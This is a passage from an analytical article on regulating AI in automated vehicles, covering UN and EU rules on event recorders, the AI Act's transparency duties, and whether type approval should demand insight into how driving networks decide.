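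The UN has made less progress on AI itself. In December 2025, two industry associations proposed clarifying the draft Global Technical Regulation's statement on the use of AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025). According to the proposal that began the separate working group on AI, carmakers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies developed them (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*).

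That group is writing a reference document with guiding questions. It had not finished by June 2026 and asked for another year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an association of American carmakers wants the document to keep to neutral facts and not pre-empt future requirements. The association accepts that the document should address risks that conventional testing doesn't capture, and those risks are the strongest reason for examining a network's internal workings.

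### What the recorder must keep

Under the EU regulation, the driving system must record 17 kinds of event, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, an abandoned lane change, a system failure and a collision. Each entry includes the date, time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event. The time only has to be accurate to within one second. The regulation doesn't require the system to store the time to collision, the objects it detected or the paths it predicted.

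In the Tempe crash, such a record would have shown investigators that an emergency began and a collision followed, but not the changing object classes and predicted paths that led them to the fault. The required events include some of the high-level decisions that belong to level 3 of the IEEE P7001 scale. Recording a reason is a step towards level 4, but a manufacturer might enter only "obstacle detected", which wouldn't explain why the network responded to the obstacle.

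The UN texts may go further. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal that would have the recorder keep visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party later adopted a revised version, which went to the June vote.

For an end-to-end system, images could be more useful than a stored TTC. An investigator could rerun the same software version with the car ahead removed from the inputs and see whether the decision changed. A few ordinary images wouldn't be enough for this test, which requires every frame and every other input the network used. Seven seconds might also be too short for a network that uses a longer history.

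### Where a duty to explain could come from

In Europe, a binding duty would most likely come from the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems include transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that these requirements apply to cars indirectly, because the Commission must incorporate them when it adopts the relevant vehicle rules.

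Their analysis points out that EU laws define "safety component" differently, and the term determines whether the requirements apply to an AI system in a car. The AI Act's definition covers any component whose failure endangers people. The definition in EU machinery law is narrower and covers only components the machine could work without, such as an emergency stop. A car's planner is essential to both driving and safety, so the narrower definition would exclude the part an auditor most wants to examine. The broader definition makes more sense for cars, but the researchers want the law to specify which AI systems it covers.

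Even if the AI Act's transparency rules apply to driving systems, they may not require a readable network. They require enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it properly. A manufacturer might try to meet this requirement with a manual and a display.

### Should approval require more insight into the mechanism?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation manages opacity without resolving it. The regulation limits where a car may drive, tests how the whole system behaves instead of how its components work, and continues to assess cars after they go on sale. Eriksson concludes that this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment, because some uncertainties remain after approval and carry over to the road.

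The text of the regulation largely supports this reading. It requires years of monitoring and leaves the manufacturer responsible for safety throughout the system's life. However, Eriksson slightly overstates the contrast between behaviour and mechanism, because the regulation also requires a description of each unit and tests with simulated faults. These requirements reveal a good deal about a modular system but much less about a single large network, which is the hardest kind of design to understand.

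The best argument for requiring more insight into how a system makes decisions is that it can pass behavioural tests for the wrong reasons. Test tracks use standard dummies in place of pedestrians, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a system could be tuned to react to these but not to people with different clothing or appearance. Such a system might pass every track test, even with the varied speeds and distances that the EU regulation already requires. An authority that found the braking depended on a peculiarity of the dummy would know to test real clothing before approving the car.

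Authorities also need to judge whether a manufacturer has fixed a fault. If a car hits a dummy and then passes the test after retraining, it may have learned to recognise pedestrians better or only to cope with that one scene. Further tests can help show which, but they are easier to choose when the assessor knows what the network responded to.

The main argument against requiring explanations is that current tools can't reliably provide the insight such a rule would demand. Two teams can produce different feature lists from the same network, and concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. A requirement could therefore encourage manufacturers to add plausible displays that have little connection to how the vehicle drives. Assessors who lack a frame of reference for auditing AI would struggle to distinguish these displays from accurate explanations.

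Requiring readable inputs would carry a greater risk, because it could keep a safer car off the road. Waymo's fleet, which has a far lower injury rate than human drivers, relies on learned numbers as well as named objects. A rule that allowed only named quantities might force the company to remove information that helps the car avoid crashes. Regulators would need strong evidence that better auditability justified that risk, and no existing study provides it.

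Requiring experiments would avoid much of this drawback. Authorities could choose recorded scenes and require the manufacturer to change one thing at a time, such as the brake lights ahead, a pedestrian's clothing or the car's reported speed, and submit the resulting paths. This would work for a decision tree, a compound system or an end-to-end network. The EU regulation already lets authorities choose test parameters and request tests on points that arise from the documents, so they could probably begin without a new law. They would still have to decide which changes to test and check that an edited image hadn't introduced another difference the network could respond to.
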